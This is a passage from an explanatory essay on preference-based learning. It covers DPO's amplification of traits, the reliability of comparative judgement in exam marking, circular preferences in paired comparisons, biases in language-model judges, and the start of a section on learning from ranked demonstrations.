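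With β = 0.1, the factor becomes 2.25 to the power of 10, or about 3,300. The odds rise to about 13,300 to 1, and the student almost never leaves out the check. Pan and colleagues say β usually ranges from 0.03 to 0.1, so the runaway case is closer to normal practice than the mild one. Geng and colleagues used values of 5 and 10, but they also divided each answer's log-probability by its length. For an answer of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), their setting of 5 acts much like 0.05.

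Pushing a trait ever further does little harm if the trait is checking arithmetic, but it would do harm if the trait is good only in moderation.

### Is the chosen source a ceiling?

Pan and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their formula. They write that DPO is "fundamentally limited by the quality of the chosen responses". Their main example is a student trained with β = 1 on rejected answers from its own starting model. The starting probability then cancels against R(A), so the ideal student exactly copies the chosen source.

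This is a special case, however. If the student in the example starts at 40%, like the rejected source, β = 1 takes it to exactly 60%. Reducing β to 0.5 takes it to 77%, and at 0.1 the student again checks almost every time. The formula does not cap the student at the quality of the chosen answers, and with the usual settings it predicts that the student will go well past them.

Their experiments do show that chosen answers matter. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model from the GSM8K experiment, on pairs of answers graded by a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, which scores a model by how often an AI judge prefers its answers to a reference model's, the untrained model scored 12.7. Training on pairs of the worst available answer and a slightly better one raised this to 25.8, and pairing the worst with the best raised it to 36.5. When the chosen answer was always the best, scores stayed between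 33.6 and 36.5 regardless of which answer was rejected. But better answers can help more without their quality limiting how good the trained model becomes.

Pan and colleagues' argument for a ceiling is more convincing when the student keeps writing new rejected answers during training while the chosen answers stay fixed. They prove that, for small β, DPO then comes close to imitating the chosen answers. In the arithmetic example with β = 0.1, a student that starts at 80% would fall to about 62%, because its own answers contain more checks than the chosen ones and the pairs now train it to check less. Surpassing both sources depends on the rejected answers being worse than the chosen ones in the right respect, and that difference soon disappears when the student writes the rejected answers itself.

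The student can safely supply the chosen answers, though. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the starting model writes the chosen answers, then for any target there is a source of rejected answers that will take the ideal student there. In the arithmetic example, a student that checks 80% of the time can reach 90% with β = 1 if the rejected answers come from a source that checks 64% of the time. With β = 0.1, that source would need to check 78.7% of the time, only slightly less often than the student.

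No answer in such data is better than what the student already writes, so any improvement from training on it clearly takes the student beyond its samples. But calculating which worse answers to use as the rejected ones requires knowing what the better model would write. Someone without that knowledge has to guess that a smaller model or an older version is worse in roughly the right ways.

### A judge who barely notices

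The same arithmetic applies when a judge reads both answers. Suppose one source writes both, half of its answers include a check, and the judge picks the answer with a check 52 times in 100 when only one has it. The fitted odds in favour of a check are 52 to 48. With β = 0.1, that slight preference raises the share of the ideal student's answers that include a check from 80% to 90%.

The ideal student has unlimited data. With real data, it takes about 2,500 verdicts on such pairs before a 52% preference is two standard errors above chance. Smaller samples can easily show a preference in the wrong direction by accident, and a small β magnifies that preference as strongly as it would a real one. A judge who picks the check 48% of the time would lower the student from 80% to 64%, and one who picks it exactly half the time would leave the student at 80%.

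Here the judge's bias is the same in every pair. Neither proof covers a judge who can rank poor answers but can't tell good answers from excellent ones.

### What the ratio cannot see

The ratio does not depend on whether a trait is good. If 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones began by flattering the user, a student that did so 80% of the time would end at 90%, as it did with arithmetic checks.

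When answers differ in several unrelated traits, the ideal student changes most in whichever trait differs most between the sources. Suppose 80% of the chosen answers are also padded, but only 20% of the rejected ones. With β = 1, the student's odds of padding rise by a factor of 16, compared with 2.25 for the arithmetic check. A student that padded one answer in five would then pad four in five. The developer may care only about the check, but a larger model's answers can easily differ from a smaller model's more in length than in accuracy.

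Real training can also depart from the formula. DPO's objective only raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so both probabilities can fall. If the chosen answer drops from 10% to 5% while the rejected one drops from 10% to 1%, the chosen answer becomes five times as likely as the rejected one, but the student writes it half as often as before. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that in such cases probability moves to answers outside the training data, which nobody has compared.

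Pan and colleagues prove that DPO does not push a model toward an answer that is missing from the data, but their proof assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. In a neural network, the same weights affect many answers, so a model that learned to prefer three bold headings to two wrote 81 on average. A student can write something better than its data only if it extends what it learned to new answers in this way, and DPO's formula does not determine which new answers it will favour.

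## Essay marking: how noisy the judges are, and what pooling them buys

The proofs about learners assume that the labels favour the better answers on average. Exam boards have studied how far human judges meet that condition, because pupils' grades depend on it.

One examiner's mark for an essay is a noisy measurement. *Marking reliability studies 2017*, a report by Holmes, Black and Morin for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, includes three history questions from exams for pupils of about 17. Six to eight examiners marked the same answers to each question, and the average correlation between two examiners' marks was 0.52 to 0.54, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. If marks roughly follow a bell curve, two such examiners agree on which of two answers is better about 68% of the time, not far below the 73% agreement among researchers in the 2020 summary study. Examiners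 agreed more on most of the other questions in the same history papers.

### From pairs to scores

Comparative judgement replaces the single mark with many verdicts from many judges. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, tried it on 564 geography essays about managing river floods, with 23 teachers and examiners as judges. For each comparison, a judge read two essays on a screen and chose the better one without a mark scheme. The median verdict took 133 seconds. Over 15 days the judges made 3,519 comparisons, about 2% of the 158,766 possible pairs, so each essay took part in about 12.

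In the first three rounds, the software paired essays with equal numbers of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, it estimated scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which education researchers usually call the Rasch model, and paired essays with similar scores. Comparing closely matched essays provides more information about the difference between their scores, so this should produce an accurate scale from fewer comparisons. The final scores ran from −12.7 for the worst essay to 10.5 for the best.

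The usual measure of success is the scale separation reliability, which is the estimated share of the spread in scores that is not measurement error:

reliability = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the scores)

The fitted model estimates an error for each score. The error is smaller for essays that were compared more often and with essays closer to them in score. In the geography study, the typical error was 0.81 and the standard deviation of the scores was 4.96, so the reliability was 1 − 0.81²/4.96², or 0.97. Whitehouse and Pollitt used a slightly different version of the formula, which gives the same figure to two decimal places.

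They contrasted this 0.97 with a correlation of 0.59 between markers on a similar geography question. But 0.97 describes the combined work of 23 judges, and 0.59 only one marker's. Both numbers in the formula also come from the fitted model, so a high reliability shows that the verdicts are consistent with a single scale, but doesn't show that the scale is right.

The essays already had marks from the real exam, and the comparison scores had a correlation of only 0.63 with them. Two noisy measures of the same quality should have a correlation of about

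√(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

which is 0.76 if the comparisons have a reliability of 0.97 and the marks 0.59. For noise alone to bring the correlation down to 0.63, the reliability of the comparisons would have to be about 0.67. Whitehouse and Pollitt suggested that the judges and the markers may have used different criteria. It soon turned out that the figure of 0.97 was itself open to doubt.

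### When the choice of pairs inflates the result

Adaptive comparative judgement pairs essays according to earlier verdicts. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that it can produce reliabilities above 0.8 even when the verdicts are random and the true reliability is zero.

Suppose, for example, that all the essays are equally good and the judges choose at random. After three rounds, one essay in eight has won every time and one in eight has lost every time. The software then pairs winners with winners and losers with losers, so it seldom compares essays from the top and bottom. The later results are random too, but the model already predicts near-even results between essays with similar scores. Few of them therefore count as evidence against the gap that arose by chance in the first three rounds.

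Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same problem with real judges. One team of examiners compared adaptively chosen pairs of essays from the English GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16, and their scale had a reliability of 0.97. The researchers then collected verdicts on every possible pair within a subset of the essays, so that earlier results could not affect which essays were compared. They used these verdicts to correct for how far the adaptive scale had stretched. The correction reduced the reliability to 0.82, which means that measurement error made up 18% of the variance in scores rather than 3%.

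Another team compared random pairs and reached a reliability of 0.70. (In the final version of the study, the two lower figures were 0.84 and 0.72.) Yet the scale from random pairs agreed slightly better with the marks of the Principal Examiner, the senior examiner responsible for the exam paper, so the higher reliability figure did not mean better scores.

The developers of the adaptive method had noticed something similar. In *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, Kimbell (2021) gives an account from Goldsmiths, University of London, where the method began. Two teams of judges had ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reliability figures were about 0.95, which implies nearly identical rankings, but the two correlated at 0.64.

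Rangel-Smith and Lynch then revised the algorithm. The original version was designed to pair essays about 0.67 units apart, so that the better one would win about two times in three. The revised version pairs essays at least 1.5 units apart, a gap at which the better one should win 82% of the time. Its reliability figure should be trusted only after at least 15 rounds, or 12 with a gap of 2.5 units. But verdicts on such uneven pairs are less informative. By the model's formula, a verdict at a gap of 1.5 units carries about 60% as much information as one between equal essays, and a verdict at 2.5 units carries about 28%.

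Bramley told Kimbell that the gap of 1.5 and the longer run of rounds should remove the inflation, but he questioned whether adaptive pairing was still worth using. Random pairing avoids the inflation but takes more rounds. In Rangel-Smith and Lynch's simulations, adaptive pairing could save about ten rounds when the judges were consistent, but it inflated the reliability when they were inconsistent. Adaptive pairing is therefore least trustworthy with weak judges.

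### How many comparisons a reliable scale takes

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 49 exercises. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Each comparison covers two pieces, so comparing each of 1,000 essays 12 times would take 6,000 comparisons in total.

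Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 data sets from several disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also advise researchers to aim for a reliability of 0.8, rather than the usual 0.7, if they use reliability as a proxy for agreement between separate groups of judges. Ten comparisons would give a reliability of about 0.70 at best, according to Verhavert and colleagues' figures, so a cautious researcher would collect more.

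More comparisons improve the reliability figure faster than they improve the scores. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) had examiners compare random pairs from 150 GCSE English essays, then recalculated the scores with some of the comparisons left out. With 4 comparisons per essay, the reliability was 0.38, and the scores correlated at 0.61 with the pupils' marks for a similar essay in another exam. With nearly 19, the reliability was 0.87 and the correlation 0.74. If both reliability figures were right, the correlation with 4 comparisons should have been only about 0.49. So the reliability figure can be too low when there are few comparisons, as well as too high when the pairing is adaptive.

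### Is comparing better than scoring?

Supporters of comparative judgement often argue that people are better at comparing two things than at judging one alone. But a comparison exercise also collects many more judgements of each essay than ordinary marking does, and combines them with a statistical model. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, separated these effects using the GCSE essays from the adaptivity study. Seventeen other examiners, none of whom had marked the paper before, had given each of the 150 essays a mark out of 40.

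The researchers took the random pairs from the comparison study and replaced each judge's verdict with one based on a marker's marks. For example, where the first judge had compared essays 131 and 20, they looked up the first marker's marks for those essays. The essay with the higher mark won, and a coin toss settled ties. This artificial study had as many verdicts as the real one and used the same statistical method to fit a scale, but nobody had compared two essays side by side.

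To see which scores were most accurate, Benton and Gallacher checked them against the same pupils' English coursework and their results in English Literature:

| How the essays got their scores | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with Literature |
|---|---|---|
| One marker | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One marker, adjusted for severity and spread | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Comparisons of random pairs, about 13 per essay | 0.57 | 0.61 |
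| The same pairs, with verdicts taken from marks | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Two markers, adjusted for severity and spread | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Principal Examiner | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Average of 17 markers | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Real comparisons predicted the other results better than one marker did, but verdicts reconstructed from marks did about as well as real comparisons. The advantage therefore came from the number of judgements and the way the model combined them. Even without extra judgements, adjusting each marker's marks for severity and spread closed between a third and a half of the gap between single marking and real comparisons.

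The comparisons were also slow. Each took 3.5 minutes, which added up to about 23 minutes of examiners' time per essay by the end. Two markers would have needed about 14 minutes to do equally well, although that estimate relies on markers' own reports of how long they took.

Holmes and colleagues also found no sign that ranking is more accurate than marking. They asked 12 to 15 examiners per question to rank 60 history answers, using a few sample answers as reference points. The average correlation between two examiners' rankings was 0.52, close to the 0.53 for marks. The examiners also compared the answers in pairs, and the resulting scales had reliabilities of 0.87 and 0.88. But the pooled marks, rankings and paired comparisons predicted the pupils' results on another history paper about equally well, with average correlations of 0.56 to 0.58.

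Holmes and colleagues were more favourable to comparisons when they considered time. For one question, about five comparisons per answer predicted results on the other paper as well as two markers did, in an estimated 12.5 minutes instead of 30. However, they did not time the marking and assumed it took about as long as ranking. The statistical model was also close to breaking down with so few comparisons.

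Walland and Benton tested a simpler way to pool judgements, in which markers gave each essay a broad level for content and another for technical accuracy instead of exact marks. Three markers working this way would need 157 hours for 1,000 essays, about as long as one marker using the full mark scheme. Their average correlated at 0.71 with the pupils' marks for the other essay, compared with about 0.63 for the single full mark. Paired comparisons also reached 0.71, but needed 304 hours. Each method had its own set of essays, and the differences between the pooled methods were not statistically significant, so the time saved is clearer than any difference in accuracy.

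### Judges who know less

The judges of the geography, English and history essays were all teachers or qualified examiners, who know what a good essay looks like. Schoolchildren may not, and for them comparing answers instead of scoring them can make a large difference. Jones and Wheadon (2015), in *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement*, randomly assigned 157 pupils in three English schools to two ways of judging the same 24 answers to a question about fractions. One group compared pairs and the other scored each answer from 0 to 100, both without a mark scheme.

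The comparing group's pooled scale correlated at 0.85 with one that experts produced by comparing the same answers, while the scoring group's average scores correlated at 0.07 with an expert's scores. The scoring pupils also agreed less across schools, with correlations between schools of −0.28 to 0.39, compared with 0.82 to 0.93 for the comparing pupils.

Jones and Wheadon did not adjust the scores for how harshly each pupil marked, but this probably explains little of the failure. Most pupils scored nearly all the answers, so a harsh pupil lowered them all by a similar amount. More likely, the pupils had no settled idea of what a score of 60 meant, whereas in a comparison they could judge one answer against the other. The study used only 24 answers to one question, so the size of the effect may not carry over to essays. But the study suggests that Benton and Gallacher's result depends on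 having judges who already know how to mark.

Students can also judge work on material that they are still learning. Jones and Alcock (2014), in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, gave first-year mathematics undergraduates a written question about an unusual function. The following week, 193 of them compared one another's answers, deciding which showed the better conceptual understanding. Their pooled scale correlated at 0.77 with that of a group of experts, made up of lecturers and postgraduate mathematicians. When the researchers split each group in two, the halves' scales correlated at 0.72 for the students and 0.86 for the experts, so the students were noisier judges. Even so, much of what the students agreed on matched the experts' judgments.

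Some of the students' errors were systematic. On 29 occasions the software showed students their own answer next to someone else's, and they preferred their own every time. The researchers removed these verdicts. One student reportedly chose the worse answer in every pair because they disliked the exercise. Pooled judgements remain fairly accurate as long as such judges are few or favour different answers. Jones and Alcock did not examine whether the students who wrote the weakest answers were also the worst judges, which would have shown more directly how well people can judge work better than their own.

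The method has also worked outside mathematics. *Ask, Answer, Assess* describes courses at the University of Edinburgh in which physics and veterinary students compared one another's assignments. Their pooled rankings correlated moderately to strongly with staff marks.

Whitehouse and Pollitt reached a more demanding conclusion, that judges should teach at the level they are judging. They gave each judge a misfit score, which measures how far the judge's verdicts depart from those the fitted scale predicts. Teachers who taught only GCSE, one level below the geography essays, averaged 1.19, while those who taught only at the level of the essays averaged 0.67. Experience as an examiner and type of training made no detectable difference.

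But only two of the 23 judges taught solely at GCSE level, so this is weak evidence. And misfit measures disagreement with the other judges, not with the truth. If most of the judges share a mistake, the one who avoids it will have a high misfit score, and removing misfitting judges will make the scale less accurate while raising its reliability.

### Errors that survive pooling

The best evidence that a group can outdo a good judge comes from the 17 GCSE markers. On average, a single marker's scores correlated much less strongly with pupils' other results than the Principal Examiner's did. But the average of all 17 markers' scores correlated more strongly than the Principal Examiner's, at 0.66 and 0.74 against 0.61 and 0.69. Much of each marker's error must therefore have been independent of the others' errors, so averaging reduced it. The paired comparisons in the same study predicted these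 results better than a single ordinary marker but not as well as the Principal Examiner, perhaps because each essay received only about 13 verdicts and each verdict recorded less information than a mark out of 40.

A model trained on pooled verdicts could thus learn from finer distinctions than any one judge can reliably make. But a reliability figure does not measure the errors that the judges share.

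Jones and Alcock also recruited nine social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus. These novices could not follow the mathematics and said they chose answers by how clearly they were set out. The scale built from their judgments had a reliability of 0.97, the highest of any group in the study, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for the two groups of experts. But the novices' scale agreed least with the experts, with a correlation of 0.64.

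The software chose the pairs adaptively, so the novices' reliability of 0.97 is probably too high, but inflation cannot easily explain the whole discrepancy. The experts' combined scale had a reliability of about 0.92, judging by the agreement between the two halves of the group. If the novices had been measuring the same quality as the experts, their true reliability would have to be about 0.44 for noise alone to lower the correlation to 0.64. The novices more likely shared a taste for well-presented answers, which were often also the better ones.

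The undergraduates faced the same risk. One complained that at least half the answers they had seen wrongly called the function continuous everywhere, and that the students who wrote those answers would probably mark down a correct one. Splitting the undergraduates into two groups and comparing their rankings would not reveal the mistake, because both groups would make it.

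## Whether one scale fits, and how far it reaches

Examiners who share a bias toward neat layout can still produce one consistent scale. When examiners value different things, there may be no single scale that fits all their judgments, even if each examiner is perfectly consistent.

### How verdicts go round in circles

Suppose three examiners compare three history essays, one judging only accuracy, another only organisation and the third only style. From best to worst, the first examiner ranks the essays A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A single examiner who always chose the essay that was better in two of the three respects would have the same circular preferences.

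If the examiners compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives the essays equal scores and predicts that each wins half the time. If nobody compares A with C, the model scores A 2 ln 2 above C and predicts that A would win 80% of the time, when it would actually win only one time in three.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) lists three kinds of transitivity in order of strictness. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beats C at least as often as the larger of the first two win rates, which here is 70%. Linear stochastic transitivity requires every win rate to follow from a difference between scores, so in the Bradley-Terry model A must beat C 84% of the time. Weak transitivity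 is enough to rank answers from worst to best, but the distances between scores are meaningful only under the linear kind.

Real preferences can pass the weak test and narrowly miss the strong one. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six foreign universities two at a time. If "no preference" answers are left out, the majorities form a consistent order: London, Paris, St. Gallen, Barcelona, Milan, Stockholm. But St. Gallen beat Barcelona with 52% of the votes, Barcelona beat Milan with 56%, and St. Gallen beat Milan with only 51%, where the strong test requires at least 56%. The five-point shortfall could be chance. The fitted Thurstone scale also places Barcelona just above St. Gallen, although more students preferred St. Gallen, because the scale also uses their results against the other four universities.

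### Counting the circles

Statisticians call three items whose verdicts form a circle a circular triad. In any other trio, one item beats both of the others. An item with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 trios, so if judges compare every pair of n items once,

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all items

Five essays form ten trios, and a trio is consistent if one essay beats the other two. If the essays have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, then 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 trios are consistent and the other two are circular. A judge who tossed a coin for each comparison would average 2.5 circular trios, because two of the eight possible results for a trio are circular.

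Random error produces circles even when a single scale fits perfectly. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C 90% of the time. With those win rates, one verdict on each pair still forms a circle 11% of the time. A circle counts against the scale only if it persists when judges repeat the comparisons. In the history example, each pair would need about 36 verdicts for a win rate of two thirds to be two standard errors above a half.

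Counting circles also misses cases where the order is consistent but the distances don't fit. On a single scale, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must add up to zero. If A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time each, but A beats C only 60% of the time, the log-odds add up to 1.29, although the majorities form no circle. A method in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) separates such data into a part that fits one scale and a part that circulates. In this example, subtracting a third of the 1.29 from each of the three log-odds leaves a scale on which A beats B and B beats C about 60% of the time each, and A beats C about 70% of the time.

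Researchers seldom check for circular preferences, according to Singh and Davidov (2026) in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. Using new tests that detect such preferences better than the classical test does, they found substantial intransitivity in real data where nobody had recognised it.

### Why essay studies seldom find them

Essay researchers more often look for misfit between the verdicts and the fitted scale. For each verdict they calculate

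standardised residual = (result − p) / √(p(1 − p))

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and p is the model's predicted chance of a win. If an essay with a 90% chance of winning loses, the residual is −3. Combining the residuals for each judge gives that judge's misfit score, and combining them for each script picks out the scripts that divide the judges.

Bramley reviewed studies that used comparisons to check whether different exam boards' standards were comparable. In these studies, a verdict usually counted as misfitting if its residual was above 2 in absolute value, which happens only when the loser was favoured by more than 4 to 1. The share of misfitting verdicts was usually no higher than the 5% expected by chance.

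That is weak evidence for a single scale. In the circle of history essays, the model predicts 50% for every pair, so every residual is exactly 1 in size and no verdict misfits. The residuals would be the same if the three essays were equally good and the judge tossed coins. Adaptive pairing also makes misfit harder to find. If the software chooses pairs in which the better essay should win two times in three, an upset has a residual of only 1.4.

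The choice of pairs also makes circles harder to detect. The geography judges compared about 2% of the possible pairs of essays. If those pairs had been chosen at random, the judges would have completed all three comparisons for only about 320 of the nearly 30 million possible trios, mostly with one verdict per pair. With adaptive pairing they probably completed more, but among essays with similar scores, where chance alone produces the most circles.

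The exam-board studies also tended to use scripts with a "balanced" performance and avoid those from candidates who did very well on some questions and very badly on others. Judges who value different things are most likely to disagree about these uneven scripts.

Some studies ask judges to rank a pack of scripts and then convert the ranking into pairs. Verdicts derived this way can never form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A pack of ten yields 45 verdicts, and only about one in ten million of the possible sets of 45 verdicts is free of circles. Bramley found that converting rankings into pairs makes the scale look more reliable than it is.

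### What the judges look at

A single scale has to combine different qualities, and in a comparison exercise the judges decide how. Leech and Chambers studied how judges do this in Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Comparative Judgement in educational assessment* (2022), a special issue of a research journal. They watched ten experienced examiners rank physical education scripts in packs of four. The examiners were told to make an overall judgement and not to re-mark the scripts. Three re-marked them anyway and added up the totals, and one of these three never compared the scripts with each other. Only one examiner judged purely by overall impression, and the rest mixed the two approaches.

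Leech and Chambers also surveyed 108 judges across several subjects. Many paid most attention to the longer questions, which they thought separated strong candidates from weak ones. Judges often struggled when each of the two scripts was better in a different way. In English, for example, one pupil might do well on the reading questions and another on the writing. A mark scheme settles such cases by fixing how many marks each question is worth. Without one, judges have to choose their own weights, which may differ.

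The scale therefore records an overall impression but not the separate strengths and weaknesses behind it. A strong reader who writes badly and a strong writer who reads badly can get the same score, which shows neither of them what to improve. Judges are also influenced by features that the mark scheme ignores. In the physical education study, hard-to-read handwriting counted against a script. So did leaving an answer blank rather than getting it wrong, although neither earns any marks. Spelling and crossings-out made no apparent difference.

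The geography judges used more relevant criteria. *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays* (Whitehouse, 2013) analysed the notes they wrote after their verdicts. When describing the essays' geographical knowledge, the judges mostly used the language of the official mark scheme, although nobody had given them the scheme. They mentioned that the decision was hard in 342 of the 3,252 usable notes, but they attributed the difficulty to two essays taking very different approaches in only ten of those notes. Either comparing unlike essays was rarely a problem, or the judges resolved it without noticing. The notes were too short and hurried to show which.

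### How well the scale agrees with marks

Some advocates of comparative judgement argue that agreement among experts is the best evidence that a scale is valid. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) disputes this. Advocates often cite the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that all judgements are comparisons, but the paper notes that he went on to call these judgements "little better than ordinal". If he was right, the judgements give little more than an order, and the distances between items on the scale depend a good deal on the statistical model.

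In the same special issue, Gill checked verdicts against an outside measure, the pupils' marks on other papers in the same subject. For each pair of scripts, he compared the judge's choice with the ranking by original marks to see which better predicted the marks on the other papers. The original marks did better in 16 of 20 data sets. For one English paper, the correlations were 0.66 for marks and 0.57 for judges' choices. Several of the data sets came from the same study, so the 16 results are not fully independent.

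Pooling comparisons helped the judges, but they still did not outperform the original marks. In four studies with repeated comparisons, the fitted scales correlated at 0.67 to 0.77 with pupils' marks on the other papers. The original marks correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, and their correlation was clearly higher in three of the four studies.

Gill suggests that the judges may have been noisier or may have rewarded different skills. If they rewarded different skills, the test favours marks, because examiners used mark schemes on the other papers too. He proposes checking whether comparisons on one paper predict comparisons on another better than marks do. If they do, the scale measures something real that marks leave out.

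### Circles in language-model judges

Researchers can easily repeat a comparison when the judge is a language model, so they can test its consistency. One simple test is to swap the order of the two answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), all released in 2024. Swapping the answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases.

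Random error cannot explain a figure that high. If a judge picks answer A with probability p regardless of order, two independent verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. The judges must therefore have been responding to position. A judge that always picks the first answer shown will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A if it sees the pairs in those orders. Showing each pair in both orders removes that bias, but here more than half the pairs would end in a draw.

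The same judges favoured answers from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. This bias may not make their preferences circular, so a consistency test can miss it.

Many of the transitivity violations that researchers find may be compatible with a single scale. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which ties accounted for 85–90% of violations. A judge might call A and B equal, and B and C equal, yet prefer A to C. This violates strict transitivity, but it would happen on a single scale if A were 0.7 units above B, B were 0.7 above C, and the judge noticed only gaps of at least 1 unit. Cattelan describes statistical models with such a threshold.

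Reports differ on whether better judges are more consistent. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that weaker judges produce more circular preferences, while *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites evidence that consistency does not rise steadily with capability. Pair difficulty may explain some of this disagreement. Judges are inconsistent mostly on close pairs, where people disagree too, so a judge's overall inconsistency rate depends heavily on how many close pairs the test contains.

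This favours training on pairs with a wide quality gap, as long as the answers differ in the quality being trained for. A judge who always chooses the longer answer is perfectly transitive, and so is a rule that always chooses the larger model's answer, but that consistency is no evidence that the labels are correct.

### Placing one year's scripts against another's

Exam boards use comparisons to extend a scale from one set of work to another. A grade boundary is the lowest mark that earns a grade, and it has to move if this year's questions are harder than last year's. In the special issue, Benton, Gill and colleagues describe 13 trials in which OCR, an English exam board, used comparisons to find out how far the boundary should move. OCR also used the method to help set real boundaries for seven exam papers in autumn 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted the usual statistics.

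The older version of the method puts scripts from both years on one Bradley-Terry scale. Researchers then draw a line for each year showing how marks relate to scale scores, and read across from one line to the other. In one of Bramley's examples, a mark of 25 on one test corresponds to about 28 on the other.

A newer version, called simplified pairs, does not use scores for individual scripts. Each pair contains one script from each year, and most scripts appear only once. Logistic regression then estimates how the chance of winning depends on the two scripts' marks. If a script with 60 marks this year has an even chance of beating one with 57 last year, this year's paper was about 3 marks easier, and the boundary should rise by 3. The two years need not share pupils or questions, but judges must compare scripts across the years to connect the two sets of marks.

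Judges also have to allow for differences in difficulty between exam papers, and not all of them did. One physical education judge compared scripts by counting correct answers, while admitting that the two papers might not be equally hard. If every judge did this, the year group that took the easier paper would look better, and more comparisons would not correct the mistake.

The 13 trials produced estimates for 36 boundaries. The estimates averaged 1% of the available marks below the boundaries OCR had set, with individual differences of up to 8% in either direction. The researchers call the results plausible because no actual boundary lay more than 2 marks outside the estimate's margin of error. But no boundary had moved by more than 3 marks between the two years, and 12 had not moved at all. Reusing the earlier year's boundaries would have missed by at most 3 marks, while the worst estimates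 from comparisons missed by about 6 marks on an 80-mark paper. The actual boundaries are also an imperfect standard, because OCR had set them largely by statistical methods designed to keep grades stable from year to year.

### Precision at the ends of the scale

The trials estimated the overall difference between two papers to within about 4% of the marks, and individual boundaries to within about 5%. Estimates are usually least certain at the extremes. For a straight line fitted to n scripts, the standard error at mark m is proportional to

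√(1/n + (m − average mark)² / S)

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the scripts' marks and their average. If the marks are spread evenly over a range, the error at either end is twice the error in the middle. Going as far again beyond the end makes it 3.6 times as large. Logistic regression follows a different formula but also becomes less certain away from the middle of the data.

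In OCR's first trial of simplified pairs, the scripts covered too narrow a range of marks, and the margins of error for the top grades were very wide. The estimates for the two highest grade boundaries studied were up to 8 marks above those from other comparison methods on the same paper. Later trials used a wider range of scripts.

The formula also assumes that the line stays straight. So even if quality kept rising in the same way, a reward model's scores would become less certain for answers better than any in its training pairs.

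### From placing work to improving it

All these studies place existing work on a scale, while preference training uses comparisons to produce new work. The nearest human equivalent is a pupil who compares classmates' flawed essays and then writes their own. Education researchers call this learning by evaluating.

Pupils who compared essays would also have spent extra time on the topic and read more essays about it, so higher marks afterwards would not be enough to show that comparing itself had helped. A fair experiment would randomly assign pupils to three groups for the same length of time: one would compare pairs of essays, one would read the same essays without choosing between them, and one would write a practice essay. If the comparing group did better than the reading group, that would show that choosing added something to reading. If it did better than the writing group, that would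 show that comparing was a better use of the time than practice. To find out whether pupils had learned to write better essays than the ones they read, independent judges would also need to compare each new essay with the best one its writer had read.

Even then, pupils who choose for themselves are both judge and student. Students who share a misconception can reinforce it by preferring answers that contain it, a danger illustrated by the mathematics undergraduates in Jones and Alcock's study. In preference training, the labels come from outside the model. In a closer human equivalent, pupils would be told which essay in each pair was better, but not why, and would have to work out the difference themselves. Another group could receive the same pairs with the verdicts reversed, like the swapped-label control for models.

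## Games and simulated robots: learning from ranked poor performances

Researchers can use game-playing programs to run an experiment that is hard to arrange with pupils. They give a student program only poor performances, tell it which are better, and check whether it ends up better than all of them. The game's score provides a clear measure of improvement. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) ran the earliest direct test on complex tasks in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. *SPLASH!* (2025), a paper on the same problem, credits them with the first in-depth study of how rankings can help a student outperform very poor demonstrators.

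A demonstration is a recording of a person or program attempting a task. Older methods either copied the demonstrator's actions or looked for a reward under which those actions were nearly optimal. Both approaches make the trained model's performance depend on how good the demonstrator is. If a learner driver keeps hitting the kerb, a method that assumes the driving is nearly perfect will infer a reward that doesn't penalise hitting the kerb.

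### How T-REX works

The 2019 method, T-REX, starts from a list of demonstrations ranked from worst to best and searches for a reward function that explains the ranking. Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations for each video game, which makes 66 pairs.

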